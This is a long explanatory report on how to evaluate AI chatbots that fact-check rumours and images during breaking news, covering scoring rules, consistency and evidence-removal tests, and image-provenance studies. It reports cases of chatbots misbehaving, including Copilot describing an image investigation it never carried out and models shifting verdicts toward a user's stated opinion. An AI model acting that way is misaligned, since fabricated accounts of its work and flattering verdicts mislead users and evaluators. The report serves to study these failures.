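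Tan and colleagues also recalculated the scores with no reward for silence, and found no discernible relationship between the two sets. Which programs did well therefore depended largely on whether silence was rewarded. The researchers could justify either rule and had no user studies to help them choose. They also admit that the 100-minute limit was arbitrary. For fact-checking, it would be safer to report results on open and settled claims separately than to combine them in one number that depends on such a choice.

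A flaw found in the scoring of programs that send users news tweets also applies to rumours. Delay was measured from when the tweet that the program sent was posted, even if the news had broken earlier. A program that sent the original tweet two hours late got no credit. A program that sent a repeat, posted three hours after the original, got full credit if it acted at once, although its user heard the news an hour later than the first program's user. A chatbot's delay should be measured from the first adequate evidence, not from the publication of the page it cites.

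### Counting the people who read each answer

Instead of measuring delay separately, an evaluator can score the chatbot's probability throughout the event. A time-averaged Brier score weights each answer by how long it stood. An audience-weighted score uses the share of readers who received it:

Audience-weighted Brier score = sum of audience share × (p − y)²

Suppose a claim is false, so y is 0, and the AI gives four answers, at the start and after one, three and eight hours. Of the day's audience, 40% read the first answer, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth. Each answer stands until the next, and the last stands until the end of the day.

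| Chatbot | Probability that the claim is true | Last answer only | Time-averaged | Audience-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Noncommittal | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Careful | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The hasty chatbot's audience-weighted score is (0.4 × 0.81) + (0.3 × 0.81) + (0.2 × 0.01) + (0.1 × 0.0025) = 0.57. Its time-averaged score is far better because it was wrong for only three of the 24 hours, but 70% of the readers came in those three hours. It is as good as the careful chatbot if only the last answer is scored.

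The noncommittal chatbot serves its readers better than the hasty one, but it never tells them that the claim turned out to be false. A chatbot that doubted every claim would score best on this example, so the average also has to include true claims.

The audience-weighted score measures how much the answers misled readers. The evaluator still needs the evidence labels to judge whether the chatbot could have done better.

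Audience shares are hard to obtain because only the companies know how many people asked a private chatbot about a claim in a given hour. For Grok's public replies, an evaluator can count views, or use the number of requests in each period as a substitute. If neither is available, the evaluator can calculate the score with several plausible patterns of attention and see whether the ranking changes.

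In the table, the hasty chatbot's later correction earns it no credit with its early readers, which is right if they never saw the correction. Unless the product sends a follow-up, a new answer reaches only the people who ask again or come across it. If one in ten of the early readers later sees the final answer, 63% of the whole audience is still left with the false impression, and scoring everyone by the last answer they saw lowers the chatbot's score only from 0.57 to 0.51.

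Evaluators should report that 63% alongside the score, as the share of readers who received a wrong verdict and no correction. To estimate it, they need to know who returned. On X, they could count the accounts that received a wrong reply and later a corrected one in the same thread, though this misses people who read without posting. For private chatbots, the company would have to supply the figure. Without it, the cautious assumption is that the correction reached none of the first readers. Readers who do see the correction may already have passed on the false answer, so evaluators should also keep the score based on first answers.

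## Checks that can be run before the truth is known

On the day of an attack, an evaluator may have only the chatbot's answers and the pages saved with them, but these are enough to find some faults. For example, if a chatbot gives two related claims inconsistent probabilities, at least one is wrong, whatever the police announce later.

### Probabilities that have to fit together

An evaluator can check whether a chatbot's probabilities are consistent by asking about related claims in separate chats, so that one answer can't influence the other. If the chatbot gives an 80% chance that the gunman is in custody, it should give a 20% chance that he is not. It also shouldn't give "police have arrested a student" a higher probability than "police have arrested someone", because a detailed claim can't be likelier than a part of it. For the first check, one claim must be the exact negation of the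 other. "The gunman is at large" is not the negation of "the gunman is in custody", because he might be dead.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied ten rules of this kind to eight models, including GPT-4o and o1-mini. The study used 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 that a model had written from news articles, all about events in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended. Software combined these into related sets, such as "A", "B" and "A and B". The outcomes were known, so the researchers could compare each model's inconsistency with its Brier score.

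They score a violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the model's numbers. If a model gives a claim and its negation 60% each, a bettor could sell a $1 bet on each for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out only $1. The paper's version assumes a market in which prices shift as people bet. For a claim with probability p and a negation with probability q, it gives:

Violation = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

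In the negation check, a model's probabilities for an event happening and not happening should add up to 100%. Answers of 50% and 60% score 0.01, which the researchers set as the threshold for failing. Answers of 89% and 1% are also ten points off, but they score almost 0.06 because the formula gives more weight to errors near 0% or 100%. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the check on 58% of the forecasting-site questions and 52% of the news questions.

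The table shows how closely each check tracked accuracy. A positive correlation means that the more inconsistent models also had worse Brier scores.

| Rule | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|
| A and not-A sum to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| A reworded has the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If A implies B, A is no likelier than B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| "A and B" lies within the limits set by A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
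| "A or B" lies within the limits set by A and B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| A plus B equals "A or B" plus "A and B" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| A times "B, given A" equals "A and B" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule with three claims | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| A equals its average over B and not-B | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The negation check is the easiest to run, but it was useless on the news questions, where the less consistent models were slightly more accurate. The conditional check did much better. In the Kirk shooting, for example, if a chatbot gave a 90% chance that police had detained someone and a 60% chance that a detained person was the gunman, it should give a 54% chance (90% × 60%) that police had detained the gunman.

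A model that always answers 50% passes the negation and rewording checks but fails the conditional one, because 50% times 50% is 25%. This may be part of why the conditional check is more informative. However, the 0.92 correlation is the highest of many from a small group of models, and stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the correlations for the combined checks.

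Paleka and colleagues also tried correcting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to make them consistent. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules used for the correction, but did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other rules.

### What newer models still get wrong

Simple checks now catch fewer faults. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models tested did very well on two simple checks, one for mutually exclusive outcomes and one for chains of claims that imply each other. Harder checks still find problems. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models short sets of invented records, such as a news source's past reports, and asked about something the records did not state directly, such as whether the source was careful.

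Suppose a chatbot gives a 60% chance that the source of a rumour is careful. It gives the rumour a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful, and 30% if not. Its overall probability that the rumour is true should be (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.3) = 66%. If it answers 80% when asked directly, the gap is 14 points. In Potash's test, the average gap was 1.5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Other models had larger gaps, especially when the records used words such as "usually" instead of numbers.

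Potash found that, within every model, answers with larger gaps tended to be further from the truth, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. This is Potash's most useful result for an evaluator because it helps to find which of one model's answers to distrust, whereas the correlations in Paleka and colleagues' study help to rank models. Part of the relationship is automatic. If two routes disagree, at least one must be wrong, but the gap doesn't show which. When the gap was large, Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct answer was usually the worse of the two, but for Claude Haiku 5.5 the calculated answer was usually worse.

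Adding irrelevant details to a question can also make a model less consistent. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measured the profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting inconsistencies in a model's forecasts of stock returns, and found that irrelevant details could raise it tenfold. Posts about a crisis are full of such details, so an evaluator should run the checks on both the original wording and a summary.

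Making a chatbot's probabilities consistent does little for accuracy by itself. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had a GPT-5.1 system with web search forecast groups of related events. Moving its probabilities to the nearest consistent set improved the Brier score by 2.8%. The improvement was 9.3% when a second model, trained for the task, also read the reasoning behind each forecast, but only 2.7% without the reasoning. An inconsistency is therefore a good reason to reread the chatbot's explanations, which may show that it relied on a report in one answer and overlooked it in the other.

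### Repetition, rewording and the user's opinion

An AI fact-checker should give the same answer when it is given the same evidence. To test this, the evaluator has to supply the same saved pages each time, because otherwise a new search result could explain a change in the answer. Even the order of the pages can matter. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model the evidence on 300 claims five times, reordering the passages each time. The model's single reading was right on 186 claims, and the majority answer from the five readings was right on 196.

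Rewording a question can distinguish random variation from a lasting fault in a model. Potash worded some questions three ways, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap between their direct and calculated answers. GLM's gap mostly changed direction with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce it. Gemini's gaps persisted across wordings, so averaging would not remove them.

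A user's opinion should not change the verdict. The evaluator can ask about a rumour neutrally several times, then in fresh chats add "I'm sure this is true" or "I'm sure this is fake". If the chatbot gives the believer a 75% probability that the rumour is true and the doubter 35%, the evaluator should compare that 40-point gap with the variation between neutral runs, which might be five or ten points. The added sentence must contain no evidence, because a chatbot may reasonably give some weight to testimony such as "I saw the police take him away".

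Telling a model to ignore an opinion may not stop the opinion from influencing it. Pavlíček and colleagues cite research in which a model grading answers shifted its scores towards one it had been shown, even after being told to disregard it. They also cite evidence that small models are the most likely to conform to answers they are shown.

### Taking away the evidence

A chatbot's verdict may be stable yet depend little on its sources. An evaluator can test this by removing the source that supports the verdict and asking again. If the chatbot had no other basis for its verdict, it should now say that it can't tell.

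In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave a model a claim and a set of sentences, and it returned a verdict with the sentences it had relied on. They deleted those sentences and asked again, for four rounds of removal. The full evidence was enough to support or refute each claim.

Their main measures track how far accuracy falls as evidence is removed. If a₀ is the accuracy with all the evidence and a₁ the accuracy after one removal, immediate sensitivity is 1 − a₁ ÷ a₀. The second measure uses the same formula with the accuracy after the last removal, and the third is 1 minus the average accuracy over all four removals. Higher is better on all three, because accuracy should drop sharply once the evidence is gone. For the first two measures, the table instead shows the share of the original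 accuracy that remained on FEVER, a set of claims about Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Accuracy with all evidence | Share of it left after one removal | Share left after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87.2% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 25% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.2% | 33% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 56% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after standard training on fact-checks | 96.2% | 89% | 89% |
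| Llama-3.1-8B also trained on claims with the evidence removed | 95.7% | 1% | Under 1% |

Standard training made Llama much more accurate, but its verdicts hardly depended on the evidence. After four removals of evidence, it still gave the right verdict on about 86% of the claims. It would have ranked first on an ordinary accuracy test.

Some verdicts that survived one removal may have been legitimate, because another sentence supported the same conclusion. The fourth round is a better guide, though Deng and colleagues concede that some evidence may remain even then. They also checked whether models were simply switching between "supported" and "refuted", which happened in at most 3% of cases. The version of Llama trained on missing evidence was 74.9% accurate on claims about climate, against 84.5% after standard training, a drop that the FEVER figures don't show.

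Pavlíček and colleagues removed all the relevant evidence at once and left only passages about other claims. Their systems still gave verdicts on 7% to 14% of the claims. The researchers don't count all of these verdicts as errors, because a model may know the answer from its training. That explanation is weaker in breaking news, where a chatbot that still names a gunman after every relevant page has been removed is guessing.

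Both studies used small or older models and claims with known answers, so the percentages are weak evidence of how today's chatbots handle rumours. The method is still easy to apply if the evaluator can control which pages the model reads. On the afternoon of the Kirk shooting, removing only Patel's post would leave the governor's statement, so a slightly less confident answer would be reasonable. The evaluator should therefore remove all pages with the same origin, such as an announcement and every article that repeats it. The evaluator can also add ten copies of a page the model has already read. The model's confidence should not rise, because the copies contain no new evidence.

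Before removing anything, the evaluator should check that the cited sources exist. Those that Grok cited about Michael Mallinson did not.

### How much a probability should move

An evaluator who asks about one rumour throughout the day gets a series of probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, show that changes of mind should, on average, match a gain in certainty. They measure movement by squaring each change in the probability p and adding the squares. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For well-calibrated beliefs:

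Expected movement = expected fall in p(1 − p)

Suppose a chatbot's successive probabilities are 0.5, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7. The movement is 0.4² + 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.16 + 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.90. Despite these large changes, uncertainty falls by only 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21.

The rule holds because a well-calibrated probability does not rise or fall predictably. If the evidence suggests that the probability will average 80% in an hour, it should already be 80%. For one step from p to a new value p′, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty simplifies to (2p − 1)(p − p′). Since p′ equals p on average, this difference averages zero.

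That average is almost no help in judging a single path. In Augenblick and Rabin (2019), an earlier version of the paper, someone watches two tosses of a fair coin and estimates the chance of two heads. The estimate starts at 25%, so the uncertainty to be removed is 0.1875. If the first toss is heads, the estimate rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, a movement of 0.3125. If the first toss is tails, the estimate drops to 0%, a movement of 0.0625. The person reasoned perfectly in both cases, but only the average of the two movements equals 0.1875.

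The chatbot in the example might likewise have been responding to three surprising but genuine announcements. A single path is suspicious only if it is extreme. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that, for a path that starts at 50% and continues until the truth is known, movement above 2.69 would be enough to reject the hypothesis of good reasoning at the usual 5% level. Too little movement on a single path would never be enough to reject it.

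With many paths, the evaluator subtracts the fall in uncertainty from the movement for each path and tests whether the average difference is zero. The earlier version suggests a total movement of at least 3 across the data before relying on the usual statistical test. As with Brier scores, the average for each crisis should count as one observation. When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting world events, they found about 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Too much movement suggests that a forecaster overreacts to news or forgets earlier information, while too little suggests that the forecaster sticks to an early view.

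Random variation in a chatbot's answers also looks like overreaction. If each stated probability has a random error with standard deviation σ, every step adds 2σ² to the expected movement. With a standard deviation of five percentage points, that is 0.005 per step, or 0.24 over 48 steps (one every 15 minutes for 12 hours). This is nearly as much as the total movement expected from a perfect reasoner going from 50% to certainty. Averaging several runs at each time reduces this added movement.

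Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, instead estimate the noise from consecutive changes, because an error that raises one answer tends to be followed by a drop. Their correction cut the apparent excess per step from 0.024 to about zero in a simulation of a perfectly rational agent with noisy readings. Five leading models still overreacted to new results in chemistry and biology tasks after the same correction.

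A related test found the opposite fault when models reasoned without new evidence. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) measured whether a model's starting belief predicted how that belief changed during reasoning. In 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning, higher starting beliefs tended to rise relative to lower ones, so the models were partly reinforcing their first impressions. Noise can't easily explain this result, since Akke and colleagues show that it pushes the measure the other way. On forecasting questions, a stronger effect was associated with worse Brier scores.

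If an AI overreacts to some evidence and underreacts to the rest, the two errors can cancel out. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) proposes checking whether excess movement depends on the strength of the evidence. For a rumour, the evaluator could separate changes that followed an anonymous post from those that followed an official statement.

The test can also miss severe overconfidence when a chatbot starts at 50%. If a chatbot starts every rumour at 50% and jumps to 90%, the movement is 0.16 and uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.09. The chatbot therefore passes exactly, even if only half of those rumours are true. Adding the outcome as a last step would expose the overconfidence, but the outcome is not yet known when the test is run.

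### When every model has read the same rumour

Evaluators can also use other models' verdicts as a substitute for the truth. If three chatbots are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. If they all err on the same claims, the majority is right only 80% of the time, so their agreement is no better evidence than one chatbot's verdict.

Models' errors overlap. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a study of 71 models on multiple-choice questions, which found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Other work they cite found that errors become more alike as models improve. Using models from different companies doesn't always help. In Pavlíček and colleagues' own multi-step fact-checking system, replacing the model that audited the evidence with one from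 another family made its verdicts neither more accurate nor more independent.

As with repeated runs of one model, two models will agree on some claims by chance, so raw agreement overstates how much they share. If each is right on 90% of true-or-false claims and their errors are independent, they will agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, their agreement is halfway between chance and complete agreement, and 50% is the better measure of how much they share.

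Peer-prediction scoring is a more careful way to use agreement. Economists developed it for judgments that nobody can check, such as product ratings. It rewards an answer for helping to predict another person's answer. In one simple version, two models score:

Score = agreement on the same claim − agreement on different claims

The second term is how often one model's verdict on a claim matches the other model's verdict on an unrelated claim. Subtracting it removes the reward for always giving the same answer. Two models that call everything true match 100% of the time on both the same claim and unrelated claims, so they score zero. Suppose instead that half the claims are true and each model is right on 80% of them, with independent errors. Their verdicts match 68% of the time on the same claim and 50% of the time on unrelated claims, so they score 0.18.

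The method assumes that the truth is the main thing the models' answers have in common. But suppose two other models repeat the most shared post about each claim, and half of those posts say "true". Their answers always match on the same claim and match 50% of the time on different claims, so they score 0.50, which is higher than the accurate pair's score even if every post is wrong.

On the afternoon of the Kirk shooting, any chatbot that searched could have found the governor's and the FBI director's announcements of an arrest. Agreement among five chatbots would therefore have added little evidence beyond those announcements. Agreement would mean more if each model were given pages from a different original source, but in the first hour there may be only one.

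### Consistent, stable and wrong

These checks compare chatbots' answers with one another or with the pages the chatbots read, so they can't detect an error in the pages themselves. A chatbot could have passed almost all of them that afternoon while wrongly concluding that the gunman was in custody. It could have put the custody claim at 95% and its negation at 5%, given the same answers in every run and wording, withdrawn its verdict when the evaluator removed the officials' statements, and agreed with every other chatbot.

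Failing one of these checks is more informative than passing it. An evaluator who can't read thousands of answers during a crisis can start with those that contradict each other, change with the user's opinion or stay the same when their evidence is removed. A person should also read a random sample of the rest, because answers repeating a false rumour that every model has accepted will look like good ones. Once the truth is known, the evaluator can compare the error rates of the flagged answers and the others. If the answers flagged by a check were wrong no more often than the others, that check is a poor guide to accuracy for this kind of news.

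## Testing whether models can trace images

Many rumours reach a chatbot as a photograph or video with the question "is this real?" That question can mean at least four things:

- Did someone generate or alter the picture?
- Where and when did someone take it?
- Who took it?
- Does it show what the caption says?

A picture's provenance is who made it, where and when, and whether they generated or altered it. A genuine picture can have a false caption. On 8 March 2026, a fire destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station. According to RTÉ, an account on X posted video of the fire as firefighting in Tel Aviv after an Iranian missile attack. A chatbot that called the video real would have been right about the footage but would have misled anyone asking about the war.

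A generated picture can also depict a real event. After strikes reportedly hit a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, a picture of the children's funeral spread online. Full Fact found that the picture was fake.

*M4FC* (2025), a collection of real fact-checks of images, divides the task further by asking models to identify the people, objects, event, date, location, source and photographer's motive. But for the final verdict, it instructs models not to answer "not enough information", even though that may be the right answer to several of these questions during breaking news.

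### Matching pixels or describing the scene

A reverse image search, such as Google's or TinEye's, turns a picture's colours, shapes and textures into a digital fingerprint and looks for similar fingerprints in its index. The search doesn't depend on the caption, so it can find a copy posted in another language or with a different story.

Finding an earlier copy of an image or video can disprove its caption, because footage can't show an event that happened after it was posted. In June 2026, posts claimed that a video of a large fire showed an Iranian attack on energy infrastructure in Tel Aviv. Full Fact's *Video shows 2020 market fire in UAE, not a recent Iranian attack* traced the footage to an August 2020 Facebook post with a caption in Nepali about a fire in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. But the oldest copy a search finds may itself be a repost, so it doesn't always show who filmed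 the scene.

Most chatbots that the Tow Center tested in 2025 instead described the picture in words, searched the web for those words, and refined the search as they went. This can lead to errors because many pictures fit the same description. One version of ChatGPT identified a photograph of a kitchen wrecked by Morocco's 2023 earthquake as being from Ukraine, where shelling had wrecked a similar kitchen. Photographs of both kitchens fit the description "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen".

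Neither method can find a copy of a photograph that an eyewitness has just posted, because search engines haven't indexed it yet. The chatbot then has to rely on clues such as signs, buildings and vegetation. Full Fact used such clues to locate one photograph of the Glasgow fire, identifying the street and comparing details with other images from the scene. Most chatbots in the Tow Center's test could read out-of-focus signs in a photograph of a Los Angeles protest, which helped them find the exact location.

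### Ten photographs and 280 queries

CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* reports a Tow Center test of seven chatbots: Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and two versions of ChatGPT, o4-mini-high and GPT-5 Thinking. The researchers chose ten authentic, widely published photographs by photojournalists. The subjects included floods in Valencia, earthquakes in Morocco and Myanmar, destruction in Gaza, and Pope Leo XIV at the Vatican. The researchers asked each chatbot whether the photograph was real, and for its location, date and source. A fact-checker could have found the location, date and source fairly quickly by following the links from a reverse image search.

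Only 14 of 280 queries (5%) produced a complete answer, with the correct location, date and photographer. GPT-5 did best, answering just over a quarter of its queries completely. If each chatbot received 40 queries, GPT-5 gave about 11 of the 14 complete answers and the other six chatbots gave about three in total. The chatbots were most accurate on location and least accurate on the photographer.

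The Valencia photograph shows how searching by description could succeed or fail. Perplexity identified a Spanish-style number plate, southern European buildings and muddy brown water. It narrowed its searches to the floods of October 2024, then searched for photographers who had covered them and found the right one. This was the only one of the ten photographs that Perplexity traced completely. Grok picked up many of the same clues but gave too much weight to a shirt that read "Venice Beach". Because the other clues pointed to Europe, it concluded that the photograph showed floods in Venice, Italy. Such errors tended to compound, because a chatbot that had the wrong place would then search for the wrong date and photographer.

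Copilot invented an investigation of the Myanmar photograph. Its answer described reading the camera's metadata, which the uploaded screenshot did not contain, and using three reverse image search tools and American copyright records. It concluded that John Smith had taken the photograph at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow on 23 June 2025. An evaluator who rewarded thorough explanations would have scored this answer highly. Evaluators need to check each claimed step against a log of the chatbot's tool use, or against the file itself if no log is available.

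Every chatbot also called at least one authentic photograph AI-generated. The older ChatGPT model did this with six of the ten. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza partly because it had found no copy in reputable news outlets or agency archives, where such a striking scene would probably have appeared.

How strongly a failed search suggests that a picture is generated depends on how often the search finds authentic pictures. Suppose a picture is equally likely to be authentic or generated, and that news archives contain no generated pictures. If the search would find 95% of authentic pictures, a failed search raises the probability that the picture is generated from 50% to 95% (1 ÷ 1.05). If it would find only 5%, as might happen minutes after an explosion, the probability rises to just 51% (1 ÷ 1.95). GPT-5 treated its search as far more reliable than it was, since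 the search missed the photograph even though it had been widely published.

The test had no false pictures, so a chatbot that always answered "real" would have made no errors on that question. The test also used only ten photographs, so its 280 queries provide much less information than queries about 280 different photographs would.

### Tests since then

The Tow Center's scores are now mainly of historical interest because companies have released several generations of models since. Another test from August 2025 shows that the ranking also depended on the kind of photograph. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that Bellingcat, a group that investigates events using public information, tested 24 models on its staff's own holiday photographs. Bellingcat dropped five of the original 25 photographs because it had published them with an earlier article.

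GPT-5 did considerably worse on these photographs than o4-mini-high, the reverse of the Tow Center's result. The results probably differ because the tests measured different skills. GPT-5 sometimes seemed to run a reverse image search, which helps with a published press photograph but not with an unpublished holiday photo. Google's AI Mode did best and was the only tool to recognise the Dutch seaside town of Noordwijk from a hotel and a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Other models named a different Dutch town, and GPT-5 placed the photo in France.

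In January 2026, *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) tested whether chatbots recognised videos made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. NewsGuard's analysts made 20 videos of false news stories and removed the visible Sora logo with a free tool. They uploaded both versions and asked each chatbot "is this real" and "is this AI-generated", which gave 40 answers for each version.

| Chatbot | Failed with the logo | Failed without the logo |
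|---|---|---|
| Grok | 30% | 95% |
| ChatGPT | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| Gemini | 0% | 78% |

The chatbots mostly relied on the logo. Even then, Grok attributed one video to "Sora News", an organisation that doesn't exist. The failure rates include refusals to answer, so they don't show how often a chatbot called a fake video real. They also don't show how often the chatbots would have rejected genuine footage. OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT could not determine whether content was AI-generated, but ChatGPT disclosed this in only 2.5% of the tests.

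Later evidence is more scattered. Full Fact's trial found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, like older models, made errors with images. In September, Grok defended the altered photograph from the White House dinner for Xi Jinping and said the utensils in Elon Musk's hand were real, IBTimes UK reports. Gizmodo compared the picture with the Getty original and established that it had been altered. None of this evidence comes from repeating the Tow Center's test, so it can't show how much the Center's 5% figure would have improved.

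### Opposite errors about the same crisis

The 27 early entries about pictures or video in Full Fact's list fall into these groups:

| Error | Entries |
|---|---|
| Accepted a generated or altered picture as genuine | 14 |
| Gave genuine footage the wrong place, date or event | 10 |
| Mistook a video game or television drama for real footage | 2 |
| Called genuine footage AI-generated | 1 |

The last figure doesn't mean that chatbots rarely reject genuine pictures, because a list drawn from fact-checks contains few authentic pictures with accurate captions.

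Some of Grok's replies treated an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, from the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, as real. In 31% of early replies, Grok accepted that the video showed damage in Tel Aviv. In another 3%, it rejected the caption but still accepted the video as real footage of a different airport. Some replies placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. DFRLab found that Grok had claimed to read "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the video, though the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

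Grok also accepted a generated video of collapsing buildings as real, citing accurate reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Those reports were evidence that an attack had happened, but they didn't show where the video came from.

On 14 December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney. Arsen Ostrovsky, a lawyer, survived with a head wound. An AI-generated picture then spread, which appeared to show a make-up artist painting fake blood on him. Grok, ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot all accepted it as a real photograph, according to Gizmodo's *AI Image Falsely Suggests Bondi Beach Terror Attack Was Staged*. ChatGPT cited the "natural human anatomy" as evidence, although the make-up artist seemed to have an extra finger.

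**Real footage called generated or staged.** Grok also made the opposite error about the same man. The Star's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025) reports that NewsGuard found users sharing a reply in which Grok called a genuine photograph of his injuries "staged" or "fake". Both errors supported the lie that he had faked his wounds. A chatbot that became more suspicious of all pictures would avoid the first error but call genuine pictures fake more often.

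Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly called the image of the Ajman market fire AI-generated. Anyone who dismissed the claim about Tel Aviv on that basis would have been right, but for the wrong reason. An evaluator who graded only the model's verdict on the caption would have missed the error.

Chatbots have mistaken old images for new ones and new images for old ones. Grok said that a 2022 video of a fire in Saudi Arabia showed Tel Aviv during Iran's missile attacks. In August 2025, it identified a new AFP photograph of an underfed girl in Gaza as a picture of a Yemeni child in 2018. A French politician who had posted the photograph was then accused of spreading disinformation. Grok eventually said it was wrong but repeated the error the next day, and the French chatbot Le Chat also placed the girl in Yemen (Arab News' *Grok, is that Gaza?* (2025)). PolitiFact traced a similar accusation to ChatGPT and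 Grok, which had mistaken new photographs of troops in Los Angeles for pictures from Afghanistan in 2021.

Searching by description may make this error more likely, because far more will have been written about an old, famous scene than a new one. Grok's answer about a video from Bondi Beach, though, had little to do with the footage. EBU Spotlight's *The Bondi Beach terror attack* reproduces the reply, in which Grok described the video of a bystander disarming a gunman as an "old viral video of a man climbing a palm tree".

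A model can recognise the kind of event in a video and still get the location wrong. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) reports that Grok correctly identified firefighters at a large blaze in a video from Glasgow, but accepted that it was in Tel Aviv. Grok also repeatedly labelled a genuine photograph of the same fire as AI-generated. ChatGPT gave the video a false origin, including an Israeli news outlet, a date in October 2024 and a street name. Such details make an answer look well researched, so an evaluator should check each one.

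Grok also misidentified genuine images from Minab. It said that footage of the school attack there came from Peshawar, Pakistan, in 2014, and that a photograph of the children's graves came from Jakarta, according to ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026). In *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?*, Chandra (2026) found that Grok gave three conflicting accounts of a single video of the attack.

### Signed records and invisible watermarks

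Companies now attach two kinds of mark to many generated images. One is Content Credentials, a signed record defined by C2PA, an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The record can state which tool made or processed the file, and when. Software can check the digital signature to see who issued the record. Some camera makers and news organisations also use the standard, so a picture with Content Credentials isn't necessarily AI-generated.

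SynthID, developed by Google DeepMind, embeds an invisible watermark in the image itself. The watermark carries less information than a signed record but is harder to lose, since a screenshot removes the record but may leave the watermark intact. OpenAI began using both for images in 2026, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

| Result of a check | What it supports | What it can't settle |
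|---|---|---|
| Valid record from a camera maker | The file's recorded source and history | Whether someone staged the scene or wrote a false caption |
| Valid record from an AI company | One of its tools made or processed the file | How much the tool changed |
| SynthID watermark found | A supported AI tool probably processed the picture | How much the tool changed, and whether the event happened |
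| No mark found | This copy has no mark that the checker can read | Whether the picture is authentic |

A missing mark doesn't show whether a picture is authentic. The picture may come from a generator that doesn't use the mark, or it may have been made before the company introduced the mark. Someone may have removed the record, or heavy cropping and compression may have destroyed the watermark. OpenAI lists these possibilities and says that its checker detects only marks from OpenAI's own tools. A marked file can also fail one of the checks. A sample result in OpenAI's *Content provenance* shows a valid signed record but no SynthID watermark.

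In March 2026, Lead Stories used Gemini to examine a video that appeared to show the Burj Al Arab hotel in Dubai on fire. Gemini found no SynthID watermark but noted that the smoke and flames didn't interact naturally with the building. Lead Stories concluded that the video was computer-generated. If Gemini had treated the missing watermark as evidence of authenticity, it would have helped the fake spread.

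Finding a mark is much more informative. When Gizmodo uploaded the fake picture of Ostrovsky to Gemini, the chatbot detected the watermark, although three free AI detectors that analyze a picture's appearance had classified it as real. Google had added the watermark check to Gemini only the month before. That same month, AFP reported that Gemini had classified a protest image as genuine even though Google's own model had made it (RNZ (2025)). An evaluator should therefore record whether a chatbot had access to a watermark checker and whether it used one.

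An AI watermark doesn't prove that a scene is false. Someone could use an AI tool to brighten a genuine photograph, and the result might carry the same watermark as an invented scene. The evaluator still has to compare the picture with the original.

### Pairs, copies and separate marks

A test needs both authentic and false pictures. In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) tested five dedicated detectors on 15 press and satellite images related to the war in Iran. They also made two edited versions of each image. One improved the lighting and blurred the background, while the other changed the image's meaning, for example by showing smoke rising from a nuclear site.

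| Detector | Authentic images flagged as AI | Lightly edited images flagged | Heavily altered images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
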